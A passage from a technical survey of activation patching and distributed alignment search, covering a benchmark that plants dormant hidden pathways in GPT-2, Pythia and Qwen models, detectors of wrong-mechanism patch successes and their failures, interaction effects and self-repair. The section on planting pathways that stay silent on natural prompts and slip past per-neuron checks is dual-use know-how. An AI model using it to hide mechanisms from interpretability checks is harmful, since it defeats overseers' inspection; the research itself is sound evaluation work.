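Flexible functions also erased differences between layers. In a small network that compares pairs of objects, rotations matched the algorithm well in early layers and poorly in the third. With the flexible function, every layer matched almost perfectly, so a researcher using it would have concluded that every layer contained the variable.

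Testing on new examples is only a partial safeguard, because the trained functions did well on unseen prompts with familiar names but failed when the training and test prompts shared no names. Testing on new entities is therefore a stricter check than holding out a random share of the prompts, and it takes almost no extra work.

Restricting $\phi$ to rotations avoids the theorem, but Sutter and colleagues argue that this restriction has to be justified by evidence about how models store information. The evidence is reasonably favourable for language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. Some variables in language models need several dimensions, so a single direction isn't always enough,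 even when the representation is linear. The score can also be misleading under this restriction, since rotations sometimes reached a higher accuracy than the model's own accuracy on the task.

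## Can we tell when a patch works through the wrong mechanism?

A detector of wrong-mechanism successes is hard to test in an ordinary trained model, because nobody knows which successful patches work through the right mechanism. Liu and Chen therefore added hidden pathways to four pretrained language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They could then switch the pathways off and see which patches had depended on them.

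### Planting a pathway

Suppose the patch is at layer $L$. Liu and Chen add new units at a layer $T$, two or four layers later. Each unit reads $\tilde{x}_T(x)$, the normalised input to that layer's MLP at the final position, and computes

$$a(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(u \cdot \tilde{x}_T(x) - b\big), \qquad b = \max_{x \in \mathcal{D}} u \cdot \tilde{x}_T(x) + \delta.$$

Here $u$ is a fixed direction of length 1 and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of benchmark prompts. The margin $\delta$ is between 0.05 and 0.8 standard deviations of the values that $u \cdot \tilde{x}_T$ takes on those prompts. The threshold $b$ is therefore above all of these values, so the unit outputs zero on every prompt in $\mathcal{D}$ and the model's answers stay the same.

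For example, suppose the natural values have a standard deviation of 1 and never exceed 3, and $\delta$ is 0.5. The threshold is then 3.5, and a patch that pushes the value to 4.5 makes the unit output 1. Liu and Chen set the strength of most units so that an overshoot of one standard deviation moves the logit difference by about 3.

Each modified model has 24 such units. Half of them read directions along which natural states vary a lot, so a patch can trigger them by exaggerating a normal change. The others read directions with little natural variation, much like the dormant pathways of Makelov and colleagues. The benchmark has four families of pathway, which differ in where the units send their output:

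| Family | Where the output goes | What is unusual when it fires |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Directly towards the logits | New units become active |
| Hijack | Into one existing MLP neuron | That neuron leaves its natural range |
| Distributed | Into 64 existing neurons | Some of those neurons leave their natural ranges |
| In-range | Into 128 existing neurons, each clipped to its natural range | Only the combination of values |

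The first three families are "unit-visible", because someone who checks individual units could notice them.

One task is subject–verb agreement, where the model continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". The other is gender, where it continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". The interventions include whole-state patches, mean-difference patches at up to five times their normal size and several forms of DAS. The study covers 928 configurations and 1,405,500 interventions. Many of these are cruder than those in a typical patching experiment, so they trigger hidden pathways more easily.

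Liu and Chen count a successful intervention as a wrong-mechanism success if its answer flips when the pathways are switched off. They call an intervention pathway-dominated if the pathways supply more than half of its decision margin (the size of its logit difference).

### Why distance at the patched site fails

An obvious way to detect a patch that works through the wrong mechanism is to measure how far the patched state is from natural states at the same site. Liu and Chen tested two main versions. The first measures the distance to the nearest natural state. The second fits a flat surface to the 30 nearest natural states using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, and measures how far the patched state is from that surface.

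They evaluated detectors by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine success. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A detector with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to give genuine successes the higher scores.

On the gender task, both distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46 across all models and pathway families, so wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Reversing the detector wouldn't fix this, because the scores were near chance (0.47 to 0.62) on the agreement task in the two Pythia models.

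Distance carries some information when failed interventions are included, with both versions scoring 0.53 to 0.84 at identifying pathway-dominated interventions. Restricting the comparison to successes removes most of this advantage. Liu and Chen suggest that genuine successes often need a large movement, whereas a planted pathway lets a small, typical-looking movement change the decision. If so, the below-chance scores partly reflect how easily the planted units fire, and natural hidden pathways might behave differently.

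Distance also doesn't account for what later layers do with the state. In a small synthetic network, Liu and Chen set each detector's threshold to catch 90% of the harmful cases. At those thresholds, the detectors based on site distance also flagged 93% to 100% of harmless changes in the null space.

Grant and colleagues had already proposed a test that takes later layers into account. It isolates the part of the patched state that lies off the local surface, adds that part to a set of natural states and measures the largest change in output. In the language models, its scores among successful patches ranged from 0.23 to 0.87. It often did better than distance alone but was too inconsistent to rely on.

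### Measuring how much of the decision depends on unnatural activity

Liu and Chen's own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks for unnatural activity after the patch and removes it to see whether it mattered. It doesn't need to know where the pathways are. The main version has four steps:

1. Run the model on natural prompts. For each answer, record the range of every later MLP neuron at the final position, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% of values at each end.
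2. Run the patched model and note its answer and logit difference, $LD$.
3. Run the patched model again, forcing every later neuron into the range recorded for that answer. Work through the layers in order, so that each layer receives the corrected output of the one before.
4. Measure how much of the logit difference has disappeared.

With $LD_\Pi$ for the logit difference after step 3, the score is

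$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \text{sign}(LD)\,(LD - LD_\Pi)\big)}{\text{median}_{x \in \mathcal{D}}\,|LD(x)|}.$$

The denominator is the typical size of the logit difference on natural prompts, so an HPC of 1 means that the patched run's logit difference falls by that amount when its neurons are kept in range.

In patched case 1 of Grant and colleagues' small two-class network, forcing $u_3$ back to zero removes the whole score, so the step detects the hidden pathway. In patched case 2, all three hidden units are already within their class-A ranges, so the step changes nothing. HPC therefore separates the two cases, which projecting the patched state at the site did not do.

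On the benchmark, HPC scored 0.82 to 1.00 at identifying patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism in the unit-visible families. The table compares HPC with the local-PCA distance. HPC-Loc is a variant that first projects each layer's activity onto a surface fitted to the 30 nearest natural examples with the same answer.

| Model and task | Distance, unit-visible | HPC, unit-visible | HPC, in-range | HPC-Loc, in-range |
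|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, gender | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, agreement | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.50–0.54 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.59–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
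| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The strong results should be discounted somewhat. In the silent family, a planted unit's natural range is exactly zero, so forcing the unit into range switches it off, which is nearly the same operation that defines the right label. Liu and Chen therefore treat the unit-visible results as a sanity check and an upper bound.

The scores are also averages over configurations. When Liu and Chen pooled all successes for GPT-2 on the gender task, HPC scored only 0.68 to 0.77 on the unit-visible families. Rerunning one GPT-2 configuration on a different GPU lowered its score from 0.86 to 0.76, and the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66. In the larger models, the averages over three random seeds were much more stable.

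Some of the remaining error probably arises because HPC measures how much the logit difference changes relative to the typical natural margin, which doesn't determine whether the answer flips. Suppose that margin is 3. A patched run that goes from a logit difference of 5 to −1 has an HPC of 2, and its answer flips. A run that goes from 12 to 6 also has an HPC of 2 but keeps its answer, so the pathway strengthened that decision without being necessary for it. This would explain why HPC was nearly perfect, at 0.95 to 1.00, when the task was only to identify interventions that the unit-visible pathways dominated.

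### When every neuron stays in range

HPC did much worse on in-range pathways, scoring 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models and 0.54 on GPT-2's gender task. Checking neurons one at a time can't detect an unusual combination of ordinary values. In the small network, class-A states can have $u_1 = 0.25$ or $u_2 = 0.5$, but never both. A patched state with both values would fall outside the natural states, but clamping each unit to its range would leave it unchanged.

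HPC-Loc can in principle detect such combinations, and it raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's agreement task. It didn't help on Qwen's gender task, where no detector was reliably above chance. That result comes from only 6 of 24 configurations, because the others had too few wrong-mechanism successes to score.

The clamping also covers only MLP neurons at the final position, so it would miss a pathway at another position or one that changes what attention heads read. This gap seems important for learned patches, since Tanyel and Ayvaz found that much of the excess effect of DAS inside the network came from changes in attention.

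### DAS often uses a planted pathway

Liu and Chen then trained DAS on models that already contained the pathways. On the gender task with unit-visible pathways, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes were pathway-dominated. They also tested a direction that DAS had learned on the unmodified model, at 0.2 to 4 times its normal size.

A third version, restricted DAS, could not use the 32 directions along which states at the site vary most, or the direction learned on the unmodified model. If the excluded directions held the model's real gender signal, any success had to come from other directions. The table gives the share of successes that were pathway-dominated for the unit-visible families.

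| Model | Trained with pathways, gender | Trained with pathways, agreement | Trained without pathways, gender | Restricted, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90–95% | 0.2–7% | 56–77% | 100% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% | 39–53% | 76–89% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% | 47–63% | 92–98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% | 31–60% | about 100% |

DAS seems to use whichever pathway changes the answer most easily. In GPT-2, where the model's own agreement signal is strong, it mostly did not use the planted pathways. On the gender task, a planted pathway was usually the easier one to use. This fits Tanyel and Ayvaz's results on objectives that reward a larger effect.

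Restricted DAS succeeded in only 8% to 26% of gender cases, and nearly all of those successes were misleading in three of the four models. On the agreement task in the Pythia models, only 20% to 51% of restricted DAS's successes were pathway-dominated. The real agreement signal probably extends beyond the 32 excluded directions. Success after excluding a supposed causal subspace can therefore mean either that a hidden pathway exists or that the exclusion was incomplete.

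DAS relied on in-range pathways much less. On the gender task, they were the dominant pathway in 6% to 25% of its successes. The experiment shows only what can happen when a strong hidden pathway is available, and gives little evidence about how often trained models contain one.

### How common is this in unmodified models?

To estimate how often patches naturally work through the wrong mechanism, Liu and Chen ran the same interventions on the original models and counted successes with an HPC above 1. They also ran the John-and-Mary task on every model except Pythia-1.4B. For whole-state patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS, the share was at most 0.8% in every model and task, and zero in Qwen2.5-7B.

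They also varied how many directions restricted DAS had to avoid. In Pythia-6.9B, when it had to avoid only the learned direction and one main direction of variation, it succeeded in 24% to 33% of cases, depending on the task. None of these 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. They are probably genuine and use parts of the signal that the exclusion missed.

In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, about 30% of restricted DAS successes on the agreement task had an HPC above 1 when one or four main directions were excluded (49 of 154 and 47 of 155, respectively). On the gender task, the counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All of these cases came from patches at the final token in layer 20. At that site, whole-state and mean-difference patches produced no such cases, and ordinary DAS produced 2 among 808 successes.

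These are good candidates for wrong-mechanism successes, but Liu and Chen can't confirm them without a known pathway to switch off. The model normally uses the later neurons involved, but here they are driven outside their usual ranges. The interventions also had larger decision margins than whole-state patches at the same site, so some could lose a full natural margin without the answer changing. In an exploratory test of Qwen2.5-1.5B with planted hijack pathways, 283 of 447 successes had an HPC above 1, but only 116 of all 447 were wrong-mechanism successes, so at least 167 of the 283 would have given the same answer with the pathways off. Clamping can also overstate dependence if later components compensate for it.

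Liu and Chen ran a positive control for the 0.8% figure by applying the same cutoff to wrong-mechanism successes in the models with planted pathways. The cutoff caught 80% to 94% of them in the unit-visible families, but at most 2.6% in the in-range family. The 0.8% figure is therefore decent evidence that ordinary interventions on these tasks rarely depend on individual neurons outside their natural ranges, but almost no evidence about whether they depend on unusual combinations of in-range values.

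### A natural direction with the wrong cause

Some patches might mislead researchers even though everything after the patch looks normal. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show how a learned map can create what they call a parasite feature by joining two unrelated directions that are both active in natural runs. One direction separates the inputs by some property, such as the subject's gender, and the other steers an output, such as whether the next verb is singular or plural.

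The trick is easier with a linear map that is slightly more flexible than the rotation in DAS. When the patch changes one learned coordinate, the formula becomes

$$h' = h_b + \big(r \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\,w, \qquad r \cdot w = 1.$$

The patch reads the difference between the runs along $r$ and writes it along $w$. With a rotation, $r$ and $w$ must point in the same direction, but with a general linear map they can differ. Let $d$ and $s$ be perpendicular unit vectors along the gender and verb-number directions. Choosing $r = d + 0.1s$ and $w = 10s$ satisfies the condition. If the runs differ by 1 along $d$ and not at all along $s$, the patch moves the state by 10 along $s$. A rotation that mixed the two directions equally would move it by only 0.5 along $s$.

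Sutter and colleagues proved that a suitable map exists whenever movement along $s$ controls the output and the two groups of inputs are separated clearly enough along $d$. They then trained such maps on unmodified models. In Pythia-1B, patches along the learned coordinate made the subject's gender control the verb's number, although English has no such rule. Plain rotations had weaker effects.

Their second case could fool a researcher because, unlike that rule, its algorithm is plausible: in two-digit addition, carry a one when the last digits add up to more than 9. A learned map in Llama-3.1-8B seemed to isolate this carry variable, and patches along it changed the tens digit as predicted. But removing the learned two-dimensional plane from the model's states only lowered its accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points.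 The same method could also use the carry signal to add or subtract numbers other than 10, so it looks even less like the model's own carry mechanism.

HPC would probably miss some parasite features because it compares the patched run with natural runs that give the same answer. If a patch moves the verb-number direction to a normal value for plural subjects, the later neurons may behave exactly as they do for those subjects. The later computation is then natural, even though the claim that gender normally controls it is false. Removing the learned directions and measuring the model's ordinary performance tests whether the model needs them. As Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, a small loss of accuracy is strong evidence that it doesn't, but not proof, since models can sometimes compensate for what was removed.

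### Training patches to avoid hidden pathways

Another option is to stop DAS from learning unnatural routes. Working with GPT-2, Liu and Chen added a penalty to the DAS training loss. For each patched run, they measured the relative distance between the later MLP activity and the main directions of natural activity for the intended answer. They averaged this distance over layers and multiplied it by 5 to get the penalty.

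On the gender task with unit-visible pathways, the penalty lowered the success rate from 94–98% to 87–89% and the pathway-dominated share of successes from 98.5–100% to 4.5–4.7%. DAS lost only a few successes, and most of the remaining ones used the model's own mechanism.

The penalty didn't fix restricted DAS. It lowered success rates from 35–66% to 17–41%, but 92–100% of the remaining successes were still pathway-dominated. If DAS can't use the genuine signal, a penalty can make false success harder without making genuine success possible. The experiment also provides little evidence about in-range pathways, because unrestricted DAS didn't depend on them here even without the penalty. Liu and Chen tested only one patched layer and one pathway layer, so larger models might behave differently.

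Grant and colleagues tried to keep the patched state itself close to natural states. For each training patch, they first work out which variable values the result should contain. They then average natural states that have those values to get a target, $h_{CL}$, called the counterfactual latent vector. The counterfactual latent loss for a patched state $\hat h$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \frac{1}{2}\|\hat h - h_{CL}\|^2 - \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\hat h \cdot h_{CL}}{\|\hat h\|\,\|h_{CL}\|}.$$

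The first term of the loss penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. This loss is multiplied by an adjustable weight and added to the usual DAS loss. In the Boundless DAS experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, small weights reduced the earth mover's distance from natural states without lowering the intervention's accuracy.

A modified version applies the loss only to the coordinates assigned to each variable, and it can replace the usual DAS loss. In a synthetic task with ten classes, this reduced the distance along the relevant coordinates from 0.032 to 0.007, with an accuracy of 0.999 compared to 0.997 for the usual loss.

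The learned maps also worked better on classes with a different spacing from those in training. Across 30 training runs, the distance from natural states in training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes. However, those runs included three different training objectives, so the correlation doesn't show whether shorter distance caused the improvement or the objectives differed in some other useful way.

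This loss may not prevent patches from succeeding through the wrong mechanism, for two reasons. Its target is an average, and in Grant and colleagues' two-class network, the average class-A state counts as class B. The loss also reduces distance at the patched site, and Liu and Chen found that this distance is a poor indicator of the mechanism. Grant and colleagues warn that smaller divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out. Liu and Chen's penalty seems better targeted because it acts on the later activity where a hidden pathway would appear.

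### A distance rule in an interpretability library

Some software already labels patches as harmful automatically. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents a library for studying reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. Its patching tool fits a Gaussian distribution to each component's natural activations, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. It then measures how unusual a patched activation $a$ is by its Mahalanobis distance,

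$$D = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu)}.$$

A deviation adds more to this distance if natural activations vary little in that direction. The tool flags a patch if $D$ exceeds 2. A flagged patch counts as pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in reward, and as harmless otherwise. The run's reliability score is 1 minus the share of components with pernicious patches, and the tool warns the user if the score falls below 0.7.

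The cutoff of 2 looks like a mistake. It would be reasonable in one dimension, but $D^2$ averages $d$ for natural activations from a $d$-dimensional Gaussian. Activations in the Skywork model that Nadaf tested have 4,096 dimensions, so a typical natural one would have a $D$ of about 64. As written, with an accurately fitted covariance, the rule would flag almost every activation, patched or not. The label would then depend only on effect size, and any patch that worked well would count as pernicious.

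Choosing a cutoff from held-out natural activations would fix this, but Liu and Chen's results suggest that the rule would still be unreliable. Their version of the Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.28 and 0.82 among successful interventions, depending on the model, task and pathway family. The effect-size condition doesn't help much either, because genuine successes also have large effects. (Their tests used language models with two possible answers, so the exact numbers may not carry over to reward models.)

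The reliability score can also hide an important failure. Nadaf's experiments patch 64 components in each model. If only one patch has a large effect and it works through a hidden pathway, the score is 1 − 1/64, or about 0.98. The run would look reliable even though its only important result was wrong. Nadaf calls the tool a partial mitigation, and its flags are probably most useful for choosing which patches to examine with a test of later activity.

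## How far does a component's measured effect depend on the rest of the model?

A patch that copies a realistic state and acts through the model's normal computation can still give a misleading picture of the component, because its effect also depends on the run that receives it. In GPT-2 small, the same attention head can look like the most important in the model or a minor one, depending on the direction of the patch. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) attribute such disagreements to an interaction effect, the part of a component's measured effect that depends on the state of the rest of the model.

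### Four runs and two effects

With a clean and a corrupted prompt, a component's output can come from either prompt, and the rest of the model can run on either prompt. This gives four possible runs, and in each one the later layers recompute from the inputs they receive. Let $Y$ be the score, such as the logit difference. Its first subscript is the prompt for the rest of the model and its second is the prompt for the component, with $c$ for clean and $x$ for corrupted.

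| Score | Rest of the model | Component | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Y_{cc}$ | clean | clean | Unpatched clean run |
| $Y_{cx}$ | clean | corrupted | Noising |
| $Y_{xc}$ | corrupted | clean | Denoising |
| $Y_{xx}$ | corrupted | corrupted | Unpatched corrupted run |

Noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE), which is how much the score falls when the component alone becomes corrupted. Denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE), which is how much the score rises when the component alone becomes clean:

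$$\text{NIE} = Y_{cc} - Y_{cx}, \qquad \text{PIE} = Y_{xc} - Y_{xx}.$$

The interaction effect (INT) is the difference between them:

$$\text{INT} = \text{NIE} - \text{PIE} = Y_{cc} - Y_{cx} - Y_{xc} + Y_{xx}.$$

So the natural effect equals the pure effect plus the interaction. (Some papers, following an older convention, use "natural indirect effect" for the quantity that Vaidyanathan and colleagues call pure.)

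The measurements used 1,000 prompt pairs for the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small. The corrupted prompts contained three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. Head L9H9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) is one of the name movers, which copy the right name to the output. Its pure effect of 2.575 and its interaction of −2.281 sum to a natural effect of only 0.294. Another name mover, L9H6, had a pure effect of 1.085 and a natural effect of −0.473. It ranked second of 144 heads by denoising but 142nd by noising, a rank that would suggest it harms the task.

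Neither measurement is an error. The total effect splits into three parts:

$$Y_{cc} - Y_{xx} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT} + (Y_{cx} - Y_{xx}).$$

The last term is the effect of changing everything except the component. The component's effect includes the interaction when measured by noising, but not when measured by denoising, where the interaction is counted with the rest of the model. The interaction belongs to both, so there is no purely factual answer to how much of the total effect is the component's own.

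### Why every component has a bypass

The residual stream is a sum, so patching one attention head changes only one of its terms. The incoming stream and the other heads' outputs still carry information about the original prompt to the same later layers. The same problem arises with any component. When an MLP is patched, for example, the residual stream to which it adds its output still carries that information.

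Having a bypass wouldn't matter if the later layers were linear, because the two contributions would simply add. But those layers normalise the sum, compute attention weights from it and pass it through nonlinear neurons. Let $\Psi$ be the function from the residual stream to the score, and let $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ be the changes in the component and its bypass between the two prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

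$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar H\, \delta_B, \qquad |\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max\|\nabla^2\Psi\|.$$

Here $\nabla^2\Psi$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. $\bar H$ is its average over the parallelogram whose corners are the residual streams in the four runs. The maximum is taken over the same region.

We can check the formula with a residual stream of one number and $\Psi(z) = z^2$. Suppose the corrupted state is 0, the component adds 1 on the clean prompt and its bypass adds 2. The four scores are $Y_{xx} = 0$, $Y_{xc} = 1$, $Y_{cx} = 4$ and $Y_{cc} = 9$. The pure effect is 1 and the natural effect is 5, so the interaction is 4. The formula also gives 1 × 2 × 2 = 4, because the second derivative of $z^2$ is 2.

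The results for the circuit's 26 heads suggest that the size of the interaction depends on depth. The largest interaction is −2.281 in layer 9 and −0.443 in layer 10. In layer 11, the last layer, all three circuit heads have interactions within 0.021 of zero, probably because only one MLP and the final normalisation follow them. One of these heads, L11H10, lowers the logit difference by more than 0.8, so a weak effect doesn't explain its small interaction. The evidence on depth is only suggestive, though, because there are so few heads and their roles differ so much.

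A late head can depend on earlier heads even when the interaction between them is small. Corrupting head L8H6 halves the natural effect of L11H10, from −0.83 to −0.41. Patching L11H10 copies its finished output, which already includes L8H6's contribution.

### What close prompt pairs do

The bound is a reason to use prompts that differ as little as possible. If a closer pair of prompts halves both $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ and the curvature stays about the same, the interaction falls to about a quarter of its size. The component's first-order effect only halves, so the interaction also shrinks relative to that effect.

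Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads by each effect and compared the rankings using a rank correlation, where 1 means identical order. The correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ in one word. On the John-and-Mary task, it was 0.919 when they swapped the names and 0.509 when they used three unrelated names. On a gender bias task, it was 0.603. The lowest correlations were in larger models, at 0.15 for the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for completing a date with a later year in GPT-2 XL.

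These correlations give every head equal weight, and many heads have effects near zero. Part of the disagreement could therefore come from changes in the order of heads that hardly matter, but the name movers show that this isn't the whole explanation.

Close pairs can also miss relevant components. With three unrelated names, L5H5, one of a group of heads that helps detect the repeated name, ranks second among all heads under noising. With swapped names, both prompts still repeat a name, and L5H5 and the other three heads in its group drop out of the top 26. The closer pair reduces interactions partly because it no longer tests the components that work through them.

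Circuit discovery methods are often tested on transformers compiled from known programs. In 99 of 129 such programs, every interaction was below 0.00001, so a method can do well on them without having shown that it can handle interactions in trained models.

### AND and OR structures

Heimersheim and Nanda had already used logic gates to explain some disagreements between noising and denoising. Suppose two components, each with the value 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, feed a third. The table shows the effect of patching one of the two inputs when the third component acts as an AND gate, an OR gate or a simple average.

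| Structure | $Y_{cc}$ | $Y_{cx}$ | $Y_{xc}$ | $Y_{xx}$ | Natural effect (noising) | Pure effect (denoising) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Noising detects both inputs of an AND gate and neither input of an OR gate. Denoising does the reverse. In a transformer, two heads might form an AND gate when the later one depends on the earlier one, and an OR gate when they do the same job. L5H5 resembles an AND input, with a pure effect of 0.020 and a natural effect of 1.082, while L9H9 is closer to an OR input.

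Denoising can also miss the early steps of a chain. In Heimersheim and Nanda's hypothetical circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then combines the two words. Denoising the neuron restores the answer because its clean activation already reflects the head's output. Denoising the head alone has no effect, so the head goes undetected, whereas noising detects both components.

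However, the sign of a head's interaction doesn't identify the gate. L10H7, a head that pushes against the correct name, has a positive interaction like L5H5's, but it is harmful in both directions, with a pure effect of −1.614 and a natural effect of −1.249. Finding out which components depend on each other requires patching them together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the cross-interaction of two components as the damage from noising both minus the summed damage from noising each alone. It is positive for the two inputs of an OR gate and negative for those of an AND gate, the opposite of the signs in the table.

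The four heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name had negative cross-interactions with all nine heads that help detect it, as expected if the heads form a serial chain. Interactions among early MLPs in the date-completion task were more mixed. Ablating MLP 1 lowered the score by 0.374, ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. These two MLPs partly compensate for each other, although both have AND-like cross-interactions with MLP 0.

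Whole groups can interact more strongly than pairs. Replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads with those from the corrupted prompt lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and replacing those of the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Replacing all 144 lowered it by 3.68, which is less than replacing the circuit alone, and this ordering held for 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The other heads help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is corrupted, so corrupting them too raises the logit difference by 1.08.

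### Self-repair

OR-like behaviour can also appear when later components compensate for an ablated one. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They measured how much each layer's output directly raised the logit of the model's top answer, then replaced that output with one from another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the direct contribution that was lost, even though the replacement could also disrupt later layers. In two examples, ablating an attention layer made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's logit also lowered it less.

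According to a figure Heimersheim and Nanda cite from that work, the backup restores about 70% of the lost contribution. The two measures correlated well only in late layers, which makes sense because few layers come after them to respond.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found at least two causes of self-repair. Removing a component can change the length of the residual stream vector, so the final normalisation rescales everything that is left. A few late neurons that normally lower the answer's logit also lower it less after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

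*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures the compensation directly. Removing the three name movers from GPT-2 small only lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by another 0.57, so their response does support the answer. Ablating the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the two separate effects.

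They also prove that no score based only on a component's own activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model can always distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their method compares each head's ablation effect before and after removing the name movers. It identified the backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best intact-model score. Removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage gave an AUROC of about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing.

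This doesn't fully agree with Vaidyanathan and colleagues' results. They found that three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had almost the same noising effect whether or not the name movers were ablated. Others changed a lot, including L10H2, whose effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Gong and colleagues measured the combined direct contribution of all eight heads, whereas noising also includes effects that pass through later layers. The amount of backup found seems to depend considerably on the method used to measure it.

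### Does anything switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like repair is usually the release of opposition that was there all along. They studied true-or-false judgements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each with one or two neurons that carry just over half of the effect on the verdict. They varied the signal in these neurons from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$) to its value on the opposite statement ($\lambda = -1$), and measured how much each later unit $r$ contributed to the verdict. For most units, the result was close to a straight line:

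$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

For example, a unit with $\text{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -1$ contributes −0.5 in the normal run, 0.5 when the signal is absent and 1.5 when the signal is reversed. In an ablation study, the unit would appear to change from harmful to helpful, even though the same rule determines its contribution throughout. Of the 81 units that the signal could reach, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three values of $\lambda$ predicted the results at other values fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

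This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least on this task, but not against interactions, because a nonzero slope means one unit's effect depends on the state of another. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so the share with negative slopes may be different for other units.

They suggest that earlier studies found compensation mainly in late layers because of the measure those studies used. The studies measured each component's direct effect on the logits, which becomes less reliable in layers further from the output.

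Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related pattern much earlier in the network. In five of seven model families, each layer's output tended to point partly against the output of the layer before, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers and appeared in runs without ablation. If two adjacent outputs are equally long, a cosine of −0.2 means the later one cancels a fifth of the earlier one. The cancellation also grew roughly in proportion to the size of the earlier layer's output, so ablating a layer should also remove some of the cancellation that follows it.

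That last step is an inference, because Patrawala and colleagues measured the directions of outputs, not how much of an answer remains after an ablation. They also found no such pattern in GPT-2, the model used in most of the detailed work on interactions.

A component's measured effect also depends on model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated name-retrieving heads in Pythia models on the John-and-Mary task, removing a similar direct contribution from each model. They then froze the heads that normally compensate. Some of these are backup heads, and others are copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict. The table gives the results in logits.

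| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Fall with backups frozen | Fall with backups and suppression heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The smallest model compensated for slightly more than all of the damage, while the largest compensated for only about a third. One reason is that suppression heads lower the logit difference by about 1.1 in the smallest model's normal runs but by only 0.2 in the largest's, so the largest has less suppression to remove. An ablation score from a small model may therefore understate a component's importance more than the same score from a large one. Freezing the backups still makes a clear difference in the largest model, so self-repair doesn't disappear with size.

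### Patching and ablation can disagree without any repair

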